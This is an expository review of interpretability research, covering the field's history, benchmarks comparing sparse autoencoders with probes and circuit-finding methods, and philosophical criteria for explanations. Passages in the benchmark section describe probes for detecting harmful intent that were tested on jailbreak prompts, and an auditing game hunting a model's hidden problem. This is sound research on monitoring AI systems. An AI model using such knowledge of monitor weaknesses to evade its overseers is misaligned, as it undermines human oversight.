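In 2019, Anthony Bau and colleagues controlled the output of translation systems by changing individual neurons. Four years later, Alexander Turner and colleagues pursued a similar aim with a different technique, steering language models by adding directions to their activations. A closer precedent came in 2022, when Nishant Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from language models.

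Barez and colleagues think circuit discovery resembles work done about thirty years earlier. In 1992, Lee Giles and colleagues extracted simple machines called finite automata from recurrent networks. Mueller and colleagues describe other researchers who pruned networks until they were small enough to read, or extracted rules from them automatically. These methods stopped giving readable explanations as networks grew. Mechanistic researchers could have learned from these methods, but could not simply have applied them to GPT-2.

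Some findings were new. Linguists had described the behaviour of individual attention heads by 2019, but Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the 2022 work on induction heads with explaining how pairs of heads work together.

The dates of two papers show which came first, but not how much harm the delay did. Patching spread within two years despite the mistaken credit. Researchers could have used the old arguments about probes, which were directly relevant, to design the first tests of sparse autoencoders.

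### People, money and larger models

The mechanistic community also brought resources that the linguists lacked. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit it with making interpretability popular. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, reported in 2024 that prospective doctoral students overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability when he asked what excited them most. MATS, an AI safety training programme, has become a major route into the field since 2021. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, have given millions of dollars in grants.

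Company researchers could also study models whose internals outsiders could not access. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. These features are latents of a sparse autoencoder, so their number depends on the autoencoder's size. In 2024, other groups released trained sparse autoencoders for the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3, so academics did not have to train their own.

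This support gave linguists practical reasons to adopt the word "mechanistic", since students and funders were looking for it. But Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that some of the money could disappear if people worried about AI catastrophe lose faith in interpretability.

Amodei describes resistance from the other direction, citing reports that the machine-learning conference ICML rejected a popular mechanistic interpretability workshop on "seemingly pretextual grounds". He adds "if true", and his company, Anthropic, has an interest in the field's standing. The dispute does not seem to have lasted, because ICML accepted a mechanistic interpretability workshop for 2026.

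### What citation counts can and cannot show

Citation data suggest that interpretability was connected to the rest of language research. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation network of 185,384 papers, consisting of papers from the ACL and EMNLP conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers they cited, and the papers that cited them. Most citations to interpretability papers came from other areas of language research. Interpretability also ranked second among the conference tracks in how often its papers linked otherwise distant parts of the network.

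This is good evidence that linguists' interpretability work influenced their own field, but it is weak evidence about the mechanistic community. Mosbach and colleagues took their starting papers from the two conferences, not from BlackboxNLP, the main machine-learning conferences, LessWrong or Anthropic's blog posts. They acknowledge that they may have missed influential work in those venues.

Their survey of 138 people in language research gives a little evidence of contact between language and mechanistic researchers. Respondents named some mechanistic papers and blog posts as influences on their work. A quarter of the answers about what interpretability lacked mentioned a big picture or unified understanding. Most respondents came from the language side, so the survey cannot show whether mechanistic researchers were reading the linguists.

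Counting papers by keyword is even less reliable. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found only 23 publications for 2024 with a search for "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning". Mosbach and colleagues counted 160 interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and EMNLP in 2023. The two counts cover different things, but a keyword search always misses similar work that doesn't use the label, as *Unboxing the Black Box* acknowledges.

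Co-authorship may be a better measure than citation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses it to study the division between AI safety and AI ethics, partly because a citation is an imperfect sign that one community has accepted another's ideas. The same method could test Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of interpretability.

### Convergence in 2025 and 2026

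Without such a study, the best evidence of convergence comes from lists of authors and organisers. Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 survey of open problems has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and non-profit groups. According to the programme of NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, the organisers of its mechanistic interpretability workshop included Nanda, a leader of the mechanistic community; Geiger, a developer of causal abstraction; Adebayo, the lead author of the saliency-map sanity checks; and Wiegreffe, a co-author of the history of the split. More than 600 people attended the workshop, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

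The communities have also begun to share tests. Geiger and Wiegreffe helped lead *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues), a common benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits and, in a separate part, methods for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm. BlackboxNLP used the benchmark for a public competition in 2025, so linguists were judging methods on tasks such as the indirect-object sentences that mechanistic researchers had made famous.

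*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports just ten methods from four teams, only one of which entered the part on variables. One of the strongest circuit entries used bootstrapping, borrowed from statistics, to discard connections whose estimated effect kept switching between helpful and harmful. The *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025) also include a new benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which the mechanistic community had made popular.

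Saphra and Wiegreffe had complained that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. By November 2026, Saphra and Yanai Elazar, who had introduced amnesic probing, were co-authors of Barez and colleagues' survey of the field. The survey starts its history decades earlier and includes the early studies of recurrent networks.

Researchers who write papers and run workshops together don't necessarily agree on what to aim for. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 ICML workshop partly around a newer debate between "pragmatic" researchers, who want methods that help with a specific safety task, and "ambitious" ones, who want a complete account of how a model works.

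## Borrowed tools tested against simple baselines

Pragmatic and ambitious researchers both need to know whether a borrowed tool works better than a simpler one. Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check against, so they either build data or networks for which they know the answer, or set a practical task and see which method does it best. Sharkey and colleagues list practical goals, such as monitoring a model for signs of dangerous behaviour. Since 2025 several groups have run such comparisons, many of them on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

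### Detecting a known concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts taken from published labels of SAE latents for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, another language model wrote texts that expressed it and some misleading texts that used related words in a different sense. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept.

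| Method | Detecting (AUROC, chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with a concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small set of extra weights.

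The SAE did badly at detection mainly because of its labels. When Wu and colleagues picked the latent using the same examples as the other methods, the gap to the best method shrank by about nine tenths. But a classifier that only counted words did almost as well without using anything from inside the model. High scores on this task are therefore weak evidence that a method extracts information from the activations that isn't already obvious in the text.

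Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 existing datasets with more varied questions, such as whether a headline made the front page. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They imagined a practitioner who picks the best of five ordinary kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B using validation data, then adds SAE probes to the options. With plenty of data, the practitioner would have switched to an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test result would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also didn't help when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did worse when some labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of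 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on a test set translated into French.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues could produce one too. Their SAE probes at first read only the last token of each text and beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. When the probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, that figure rose to 19.6 per cent, but it fell to 8.7 per cent when the baseline could also read the whole text. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard enough on the baseline.

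Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained probes to detect whether a user intends harm, a task with an obvious use. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some test prompts contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests. Others turned a harmful-sounding request into a harmless one, for example by asking the model only to put the text in capitals.

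Smith and colleagues expected a probe on a few SAE latents to ignore accidental features of the training prompts and so work better on new kinds of prompts. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training but did worse on the new kinds, while an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. Partly because of these results, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

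Newer SAEs have not clearly changed this. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types from 2023 and 2024 and saw a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a new training objective that brought no gain on 113 probing tasks when the probes used one, two or five latents. This test was a pilot with a single pair of SAEs on a small model, so it rules out very little.

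Artificial data with known features allow a more direct test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first reported that SAEs recovered 9 per cent of these features. In the conference version, three of four leading types of SAE recovered 7 to 9 per cent, even though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. How far this applies to language models depends on how closely the artificial data resemble real activations.

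### Steering a model

For steering, Wu and colleagues had a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a 0 on any rating makes the score 0, so a method can't score well just by forcing "baseball" into every sentence.

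Prompting won easily, as expected, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Comparing each method's detection and steering scores in the table is more informative. The linear probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst methods for steering, a gap that Joshi and colleagues also describe. Choosing a better latent for detection did not improve steering either. One possible reason, suggested by Garg and colleagues' work on superposition, is that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that stores it.

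The SAE's steering score of 0.165 is no longer the best available evidence of how well SAE latents steer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the published labels caused the low score, and relabelled latents of Gemma 2 9B with the tags users attach to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. A latent received the tag "baseball" if it was active in most posts with that tag and few without it. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several sites, the latents steered about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. A random sample of 100 latents with their old labels steered about as poorly as before.

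This is good evidence that bad labels lowered the SAEs' scores, but it doesn't show that SAEs now match LoRA. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own 500 concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen used topics that their method selected as good matches. Those topics also seem easier, because prompting did better on them too. A fair comparison would require training LoRA on the same topics.

Researchers still use AxBench, though not always to test SAEs. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) includes a November 2026 run on the smaller Gemma model that compares LoRA with another trained method, the shift adapter. The shift adapter came within 6 per cent of LoRA's steering score.

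### Locating circuits and variables

Tools from causal inference have done better against their baselines. The MIB benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods for finding circuits in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It covers four kinds of task, including the indirect-object sentences, arithmetic and school science questions. Each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The researchers run circuits of ten sizes, from the top 0.1 per cent of connections to all of them, and measure the average gap between the circuit's faithfulness and 1, so a perfect method scores 0.

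A random ranking scores about 0.75 because random circuits recover almost nothing until they include the whole model. The gap stays at 1 throughout the first half of the range, then falls in a straight line to 0 over the second half because the benchmark interpolates between sizes. The two halves contribute 0.5 and 0.25 to the score.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to perform the indirect-object task using a circuit they had specified. Because they knew the circuit, they could score how well each ranking separates the true connections from the rest.

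| Method | GPT-2, gap (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5, gap (lower is better) | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG, inputs version | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The first two columns of scores are for indirect-object sentences. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate what patching each connection would do. The information flow routes method keeps a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input, and it involves no intervention.

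On GPT-2 and Qwen, EAP-IG does far better than information flow routes, which use no interventions. But the score for those models itself comes from patching, which gives an advantage to methods that estimate the effects of patches. On the network built with a known circuit, information flow routes tie with one version of EAP-IG and lose to the other. This is only one network, but the result suggests that part of the gap on GPT-2 and Qwen comes from the choice of metric. Patching each connection individually does poorly, which is surprising because it measures each effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change together.

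Entries in the 2025 competition, reported by Arad and colleagues, improved only slightly on the previous best circuit scores. On GPT-2, for example, several entries scored 0.02, which patching had already achieved. Scores this close to 0 leave little room to measure further improvement on the easier tasks.

The second part of MIB tests whether a method can find a variable inside an activation vector. In one task, the experimenter tries to change the continent a model assigns to a city without changing the country or the language. The figures below show the percentage of swaps that had the expected result in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

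| What the experimenter swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Selected SAE latents | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| The same, with a nonlinear step (competition entry) | 84 | 70 | 72 |

The method in the last row replaces distributed alignment search as the best performer. Arad and colleagues call for more controls before anyone treats such a gain as better understanding, because a nonlinear method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this problem on random networks.

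Unlike the SAE, distributed alignment search also learned from the proposed algorithm. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat its score as an upper bound for methods that learn without such an algorithm.

### Finding what nobody had specified

In all these tests, researchers specify the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be weaker for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. They think this distinction reconciles the negative and positive results.

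Smith and colleagues used SAE probes to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and they removed these differences before running the main comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for punctuation could distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

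Another latent led the researchers to errors in CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled by people as grammatical or not. The latent responded to sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labeled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the 1,000 labels checked. On the sentences with disputed labels, a classifier using only that latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

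In both cases, the researchers later reached the same conclusion with logistic regression. This is a fair objection to the claim that only an SAE could have revealed the problem. It is weaker evidence that logistic regression would have led them to discover it, because by then they knew what they were looking for. Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found their formatting problem without SAEs, given more time.

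The clearest win over a baseline that Smith and colleagues mention comes from Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who used SAE latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for describing text patterns. This worked better than the alternatives when there was little labelled data. Smith and colleagues consider such applications rather niche, and suspect that SAEs can easily capture a concept this simple.

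In an online discussion of the DeepMind report, Sam Marks gives a more ambitious example. A classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. Marks and colleagues had a person look through the latents and remove those related to gender. This method requires no labelled data that separate gender from profession. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still thinks the approach could work where there is no list of words to delete.

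Marks also describes an auditing game, in which researchers investigate a model for a hidden problem. Searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good baseline, so SAEs were less necessary than they had first appeared. Another participant in the discussion liked recent work on attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another across layers, as a source of hypotheses, but was unsure whether such tools suggest better hypotheses than methods that don't require access to a model's internals.

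Successes are clearer in small networks. Sharkey and colleagues cite a transformer that learned to add numbers modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face. The network used Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers could not have learned that it used this method from its correct answers alone.

### What a losing score leaves open

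Marks argues that the DeepMind experiment tested a hypothesis that is not specific to SAEs, namely that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. In Marks's view, even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not produce probes that cope better with new data. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a slightly lower score would have been fine, but that the large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept.

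That could happen in at least two ways. The SAE may have missed a concept that the model has, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe succeeds by combining many other concepts. Another commenter raised the possibility that the model's concept of harm differs slightly from the benchmark's, so an SAE that captured it exactly would lose points. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as refusing a request, instead of whether they match human labels.

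MIB has the same difficulty with addition. Its proposed algorithm for two-digit sums carries a 1 when the units column overflows. If we take 17 + 25 and swap in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the answer should change from 42 to 32. No method produced this change reliably. In Gemma the results were no better than chance, and in Llama distributed alignment search was right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 53 for the competition entry that had done well on cities. Mueller and colleagues note that these models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a form that none of the methods can read. A low score could therefore mean either that the tool is poor or that the hypothesis about the model is wrong.

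The language model that scores the responses can also be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave a concept rating of 0 to several responses that were plainly about the right topic.

### Isolating the effect of borrowing

To measure what a borrowed idea contributes, researchers would have to hold the model, examples, labels, computing budget and tuning time constant. MIB comes closest to this for sparse coding. It uses the same procedure and the same examples to learn which neurons or SAE latents to swap, so the main difference is whether the units come from a learned dictionary. In the table for Llama, neurons did better than SAE latents on all three properties. This result is more damaging to SAEs than their loss to distributed alignment search, though it covers only particular SAEs and concepts chosen in advance.

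Most of the other comparisons change several things at once. A linear probe differs from an SAE in its training data and labels as well as in not being sparse. Probes were also borrowed from neuroscience, earlier than SAEs were borrowed, so an SAE losing to a probe is not evidence against borrowing tools. Of the main alternatives to SAEs in AxBench, prompting and LoRA draw least on the four disciplines. They are alternatives only for practical control, and neither explains what happens inside the model.

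A better experiment would plant the same hidden flaws in several models and ask similar teams to find them, with only some teams allowed to use SAEs or patching. It would have to be blind, so that no baseline benefited from a discovery made with another tool. Even this would measure only the tools as they are now. Nobody can rerun the history of the field without Hubel and Wiesel or Pearl, and researchers might well have thought of switching off a unit to see its effect without hearing of brain lesions. Comparing the field before and after it borrowed each idea doesn't help much, because the models, the funding and the number of researchers all grew over the same years.

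## Competing criteria for a good explanation

Benchmarks such as AxBench and MIB test how well a tool does a task, but researchers also judge explanations by standards from the older disciplines. A claim can meet some of these standards and fail others. "This direction represents sentiment" is a convenient example because several groups have tested versions of it.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models that separates praise from criticism. They filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with positive or negative words and recorded the activations at the adjective. They fitted a direction with each of five methods, including distributed alignment search and taking the difference between the average positive and negative activations. In the first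 layer of GPT-2 small, any two of the five directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, while none had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction.

### One claim, seven criteria

People can interpret this direction. Tigges and colleagues fitted it using 60 English adjectives, then coloured the words of a text by their position along it. The most extreme words were recognisably positive or negative, even in a French translation of Harry Potter. The researchers also had GPT-4 label the most extreme 0.1 per cent of words at each end in a sample of web text, and its labels matched the direction for 78 to 89 per cent of those words, depending on the fitting method.

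The direction does less well at reconstruction. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 3,536 short texts about 221 events, with a good and a bad version of each event in eight styles, such as formal, casual or suitable for children. For each pair, they subtracted the bad version's activations from the good version's. Averaged over new events, these differences lay close to one shared direction, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.95 in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. But that direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of a typical single difference.

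A made-up case shows how both can be true. Suppose two differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), which lies along the first axis, but that axis accounts for only 1/(1² + 2²) = 20 per cent of each difference's squared length. In the real models, some of the remainder concerned tone and audience. Du and colleagues removed the sentiment direction and steered Llama along the tone components that remained. Judges preferred the steered text for the intended tone 92.8 per cent of the time, and 98.7 per cent of outputs kept the requested sentiment.

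Sparsity raises a different problem, because it favours another description of the same activations. Tigges and colleagues also found a direction x for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If y is the sentiment direction, x + y represents "positive" and x − y represents "negative". These two directions span the same plane as x and y, so either pair can reconstruct the same activations. But if x and y are perpendicular and have length 1, the sparsity penalty for a positive word is 2 using x and y, and 1.41 using x + y and x − y scaled to length 1. An SAE would therefore tend to learn separate latents for positive and negative words, instead of a single sentiment direction.

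Sentiment is easy to decode from a network, but this is weak evidence that the network has learned to represent it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that decoding sentiment from trained BERT did not clearly work better than decoding it from random networks. A random network is less useful as a control for causal effects, because it cannot classify sentiment in the first place. Tigges and colleagues instead used random directions in the trained network. They took real film reviews that Pythia 2.8B had classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction from every token in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1 per cent.

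Showing a causal effect is still weaker than showing that the model matches an algorithm. The simplest candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, sentiment, which decides the answer. If the model follows it, replacing the sentiment value with one from a review of the opposite sentiment should flip the model's answer. In Pythia 1.4B, swapping values along the direction found by distributed alignment search flipped the answer for every template review but only 53.5 per cent of real ones. With the direction found by a linear probe, the swap flipped the answer for 86.4 per cent of template reviews and 16.8 per cent of real ones.

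The last criterion is usefulness. Adding negative multiples of the direction made the continuation of a glowing review increasingly negative while keeping it coherent. An instruction to write a negative review might work just as well, and prompting easily outperformed the other methods in AxBench's steering test. The direction isn't needed to sort reviews either, because Pythia 1.4B labelled 83 per cent of the test phrases correctly when prompted to do so.

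The table shows how results about sentiment can pass one criterion and fail another.

| Result | Passes | Fails | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe's direction shifts the logit difference on real reviews by 31%, but flips only 16.8% of answers | Causal effect | Matching an algorithm | Observed in Pythia 1.4B |
| A probe beats guessing but not random networks | Decodable | Null model | Observed in BERT |
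| SAE latents for praise and criticism have clear labels and reconstruct well, but deleting them changes no answers | Readable; sparse and accurate | Causal effect | Hypothetical |
| A flexible map passes the swap test, but also does so on a random network | Matching an algorithm | Null model | Hypothetical for sentiment; observed for the order of names |
| A direction beats every control, but a prompt works better | Causal effect; null model | Useful | Hypothetical |
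| A vector reliably softens angry replies, but nobody can say what it stands for | Useful | Readable | Hypothetical |

### Declaring the questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that authors declare three choices: which questions an explanation should answer and how much each counts, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure error. The score of an explanation e is then

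L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the error measure and a lower score is better.

For the sentiment claim, the questions could be what the model answers after swaps between reviews of opposite sentiment. The admissible explanations could be all single directions, with an error of 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The explanation predicts that every swap will flip the answer. With the best layer for each test, the direction from distributed alignment search has an average error of 0 on template reviews and 1 − 0.535 = 0.465 on real ones. If half the questions use each kind of review, the average error is about 0.23. Each figure is correct for its own set of questions, so a reader needs to know which questions the author chose.

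With these choices, L is one minus the interchange-intervention accuracy used in causal abstraction. Other choices give the error of a probe or the unfaithfulness of a circuit. This lets researchers compare methods by their assumptions, and it separates four problems that can otherwise look alike:

- **Estimation error** comes from limited data or an unreliable search. When Tigges and colleagues searched for a two- or three-dimensional space instead of a line, the share of real reviews flipped fell from 53.5 to 49.0 and 39.4 per cent. A plane could combine the best line with a direction that has no effect, so the best plane should do about as well. The search probably fitted the templates too closely.
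- **Misspecification** means that even the best admissible explanation fits poorly. In GPT-2 small, swapping a sentiment circuit's full activations at the adjective and verb flipped 97 per cent of template answers, but swapping only the sentiment direction flipped 58.3 per cent. One direction may not be enough there.
- **Non-identifiability** means that several explanations fit equally well. "Charged and sentiment" and "positive and negative" are an example, though authors could declare this a harmless symmetry because both pairs describe the same plane.
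- **A mismatch between estimand and claim** occurs when the measured quantity is not the one the claim is about, as when someone cites a probe's accuracy as evidence that BERT computes sentiment.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests different remedies for non-identifiability depending on its source. If many explanations fit because the set of admissible explanations is too flexible, researchers can restrict that set, but if they fit because the network has redundant pathways, researchers need more varied interventions. Removing some of the questions an explanation must answer never helps, because every explanation that answered the full list without error also answers the remaining questions.

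The scheme gives authors no way to decide whether template reviews matter more than real ones. Authors could also still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, although readers could see that choice and object to it. In the paper, the notation is optional as long as authors could state their three choices if asked.

### Valid explanations and explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define which explanations count as mechanistic. A valid explanation must be about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, trace a causal chain without gaps, and be falsifiable.

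The sentiment claim is about the network and is falsifiable. It is harder to say whether the claim refers to something real, because any list of numbers of the right length defines a direction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to judge whether activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the model treat an input as having a property it lacks. The sentiment direction passes all three at least partly, since swaps made Pythia 1.4B treat about half of the real reviews as having the opposite sentiment.

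The claim "this direction represents sentiment" fails the requirement for a causal chain without gaps. A direction is only one link, so by this definition the claim is only part of an explanation. Tigges and colleagues identified more links for the template task in GPT-2 small. Nine attention heads pick up sentiment from the adjective and verb, write some of it at the later word "movie", and read from all three words to choose the answer. They studied the MLP layers much less, but suspect that these layers help reverse the sentiment of negated words.

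Several valid explanations may still compete. For example, two groups proposed contradictory mechanisms for how the same small network performs an algorithmic task. For such cases, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation assigns to the data available when researchers devised it, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to new data. The sentiment direction has high accuracy on the templates but much lower fruitfulness on real reviews.

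Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation connects observations:

co-explanation = log [ P(all the data | E) / product of P(each observation | E) ]

Suppose that, under an explanation E, one sentiment value determines both a model's next word and its star rating. Before we see the review, the word and the rating each have a 1/2 probability of being favourable. Under E, the probability that both are favourable is also 1/2. If two independent values determined them, it would be 1/4. The co-explanation is therefore log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit.

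An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

Suppose we add "except in sarcastic reviews", which takes 10 bits to state. If this makes the observed answers 32 times as probable, accuracy improves by only 5 bits and the exception isn't worth adding. If it makes them a million times as probable, accuracy improves by about 20 bits and we should keep it.

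Such calculations depend on how we measure complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. A sentiment direction in GPT-2 small is one thing by the first measure, but writing it down takes 768 numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, but a researcher still has to decide what to do when these conflict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts virtues as a way to restrict or rank admissible explanations, but adds that they do not always identify a single best one.

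In their list of remaining problems, Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches: starting with a network's parts and asking what each does, or starting with a concept and looking for it in the network. Tigges and colleagues took the second approach. Sharkey and colleagues warn that it requires a well-defined concept and carefully chosen data, because a probe detects anything that correlates with its labels. Positive and negative reviews, for example, tend to differ in topic and wording as well as sentiment, which is why Du and colleagues matched their texts. Researchers who start with the parts must rely on current methods for splitting up a network, which lack solid theoretical foundations. If an SAE contained no latent for sentiment, they would not know whether to doubt the SAE or the concept.

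### Realism

Realists hold that a network implements one true algorithm and that a good explanation describes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal description the network's ur-explanation. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer.

Their main argument adapts one from the philosophy of science. If a physical theory keeps predicting new observations correctly, it is probably close to the truth, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. By the same reasoning, a network that performs well on text it has never seen probably represents real properties of the world, and an explanation that predicts the network's activations at every layer and remains accurate when researchers intervene on the network probably describes how it works.

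This is a good reason to think that successful explanations are roughly right, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further conclusion, that the ur-explanation is unique, doesn't follow. In the tiny networks that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively, more than one algorithm passed the same swap test. A realist can reply that further interventions might distinguish between those algorithms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves room for realism but argues that realists need evidence that singles out one algorithm before they can claim to have found it.

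An explanation can also be true without being good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a complete record of a network's arithmetic on one input is always available and always correct, but it is too long and gives too little insight to help anyone. They accept that the best explanation depends on which concepts its readers already have and what they want to do with it.

### Pluralism

Pluralists take this dependence further. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that a network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. A nerve cell's firing can be a single step in one mechanism and also the result of a lower-level mechanism involving ion channels. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports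 causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

This changes how we interpret the splitting of latents in larger SAEs. Researchers often treat splitting as a sign that they have not yet found the right features. A pluralist would say that "positive" may be the right unit for predicting a film rating, while "positive about the acting" may be better for summarising the review. Tigges and colleagues suspected that their sentiment direction would split in this way.

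One worry is that pluralism makes failure impossible, because a researcher can always say that a disappointing explanation serves some other purpose. A possible reply is that researchers can choose different questions, but once they declare a question and fix the admissible explanations and the error measure, the network determines which explanations score best.

Pluralism also can't account for every inconsistency. When Paulo and Belrose retrained an SAE with only the random seed changed, many of its features were different. Their purpose was the same each time, so a difference in purpose can't explain the variation.

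Williams and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "feature". The vehicle is the thing inside the network, such as a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as positive sentiment. Whether GPT-2 uses one direction or two is a question about the vehicle, while the question about content is whether the direction represents sentiment in general or only praise of films. Finding the same direction with five fitting methods, all using words from film reviews, is weak evidence about the content, and tests on other kinds of text are better evidence.

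### Pragmatism

Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests with objective results that stand in for the team's larger goal of making advanced AI safe. A proxy task is suitable only if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to that goal.

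The team's best argument is its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved their trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but could not say what a lower error meant or how low it needed to be. It learned far more by testing whether SAE probes worked better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not.

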